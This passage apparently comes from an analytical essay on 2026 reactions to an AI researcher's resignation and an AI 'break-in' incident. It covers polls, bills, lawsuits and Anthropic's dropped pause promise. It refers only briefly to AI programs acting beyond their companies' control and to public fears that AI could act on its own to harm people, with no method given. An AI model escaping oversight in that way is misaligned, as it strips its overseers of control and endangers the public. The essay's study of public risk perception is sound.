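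During the surge, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios thought this made Coxon's warning much more explosive. But Geoffrey Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for years without any such reaction, so the size of the number can't explain the difference in reaction. Unlike Hinton's, Hubinger's estimate came from someone still working at the company, and it covered ten years instead of the 30 that Hinton had given in December 2024. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, the threshold used on American flood maps.

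The order of events doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of the vivid-event prediction. The break-in was direct evidence that companies could lose control of their systems, and the resignation was only one man's opinion about where this would lead, yet the resignation seems to have caught more of the public's attention. Perhaps people find it easier to picture a man quitting his job than 700 programs on a message board. Or the incidents may have prepared the audience, so that a warning that would have reached a million people in February reached 100 million in September. View counts can't settle this, because they measure how often X displayed a post, and they don't exist for the break-in.

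### What the polls recorded

Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found widespread worry about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after he left. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

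Comparing these figures with YouGov's 43% in 2025 doesn't show that concern rose by 20 or 30 points, because the questions differ. Concern that AI "could potentially threaten" survival is a weaker position than concern that it will end the human race, so more people will agree with it at any given time.

The changes were smaller when the same pollster repeated a question. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its March poll, taken before the break-in and the resignation. But the question is about daily life, so people could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

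Support for slowing AI down was also high before the summer. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, had found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that AI was safe. That is about twice the share that chose to stop when Quinnipiac offered milder options, so the wording of the question seems to matter at least as much as the news.

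The clearest change over time was a growing political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If the incidents had taught people in general that AI was dangerous, concern should have risen in both groups. Liberals may have heard more about the incidents, or distrusted AI companies more for other reasons. Much of the rise could also have come before July, since the comparison covers three years.

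Politicians, campaigners and courts were still busy with AI risk in early December 2026, three months after Coxon resigned, but that is too soon to test the prediction that concern will fade. Flood insurance take-up was slightly higher in the year after a flood than in the year of the flood, and companies near a hurricane kept adding to their cash holdings for four quarters. If public concern about AI follows either pattern, it should still have been near its peak in December.

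### What governments did next

Most of the responses were statements. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore comply without changing what it does. Two weeks later, according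 to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, though no country has to meet that deadline.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. Reason reported in November that the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It hasn't become law. Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI before Coxon resigned, so the resignation didn't give him the idea, though it may have helped him find an audience.

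Lawsuits could bind companies sooner than new legislation, because they rely on laws that already exist. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A Tokyo court cleared the former executives of the company that ran the Fukushima plant on the same question of foreseeability. On 12 November, several nonprofits asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies. Claims Journal reported that they cited warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Such warnings may matter in court as evidence of what the companies knew, even if they haven't persuaded many voters.

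None of these responses had imposed a new duty on AI companies by early December. The binding rules in the table above all date from before the break-in, when the public was paying less attention. But the lack of new rules isn't good evidence that concern has no effect, because laws take time to pass. The EU Act took more than three years from proposal to law, and California's SB 53 took about nine months. A law prompted by Coxon's post would be quick if it passed by mid-2027.

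### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to pausing training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to do this unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

The same competitive pressure drove disaster myopia in banking, but Anthropic's staff still recognized the danger. The head of its alignment research thinks extinction within ten years is more than 10% likely. The threshold rule can't explain why a company whose own experts give such estimates weakened its promise. The public-good problem explains it better, since a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden. Consistent with this, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in June that Anthropic had proposed an industry-wide slowdown.

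A less charitable explanation is that pausing would have cost Anthropic a great deal of money in the year it planned to sell shares to the public. A binding rule that applied equally to every company would help distinguish the two explanations, because Anthropic should welcome the rule if it only feared falling behind its rivals and resist it if it was protecting its revenue.

The February decision drew its most prominent criticism on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

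### Separating the events from everything else

Researchers could measure the effect of a flood on insurance by comparing flooded towns with dry ones in the same year. Almost everyone who follows the news heard about Coxon at the same time, so there is no similar comparison group. Much else also changed in 2026, which makes any effect harder to isolate.

In polls that Lichtenberg cites, Americans went from evenly split on data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, to mostly opposed in February and March. By September, 77% of people in one survey worried about higher electricity prices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a backlash that until then had mostly concerned jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. People already angry about their electricity bills may be quicker to believe that the same companies are endangering their lives.

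Campaigners were also trying to produce this kind of surge. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive that used sponsored posts, partnerships with popular YouTubers and a fellowship for online video makers to try to persuade the public that superintelligent AI could end civilization. The trailer for a documentary on the subject had 5.8 million views. In Washington, AI safety had been gaining attention since the spring. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream* attributed this to the release of new models with strong hacking abilities, and reported that American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI safety in Beijing in May.

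Lichtenberg also suggests the post may have succeeded partly by luck. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so an early push from an algorithm or a few popular accounts can help one post change many people's minds when an equally good earlier post did not. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If the post did spread this way, it is a mistake to ask what made Coxon's message special, because nobody would be asking about it if Sharma's had spread instead.

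Better evidence may already exist. Polling firms often interview people over a week or more, so any AI survey under way on 8 September will have reached some people before Coxon's post and others after it. Comparing the two groups would remove slower influences, such as electricity prices and the campaign, because these hardly change in a few days. For longer-term changes, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked representative samples of Americans the same questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. Both surveys took place before Coxon resigned, and the second was mostly or wholly complete before the news of the break-in. Repeating the questions each year would show whether concern rose and how quickly it faded, but not which event was responsible.
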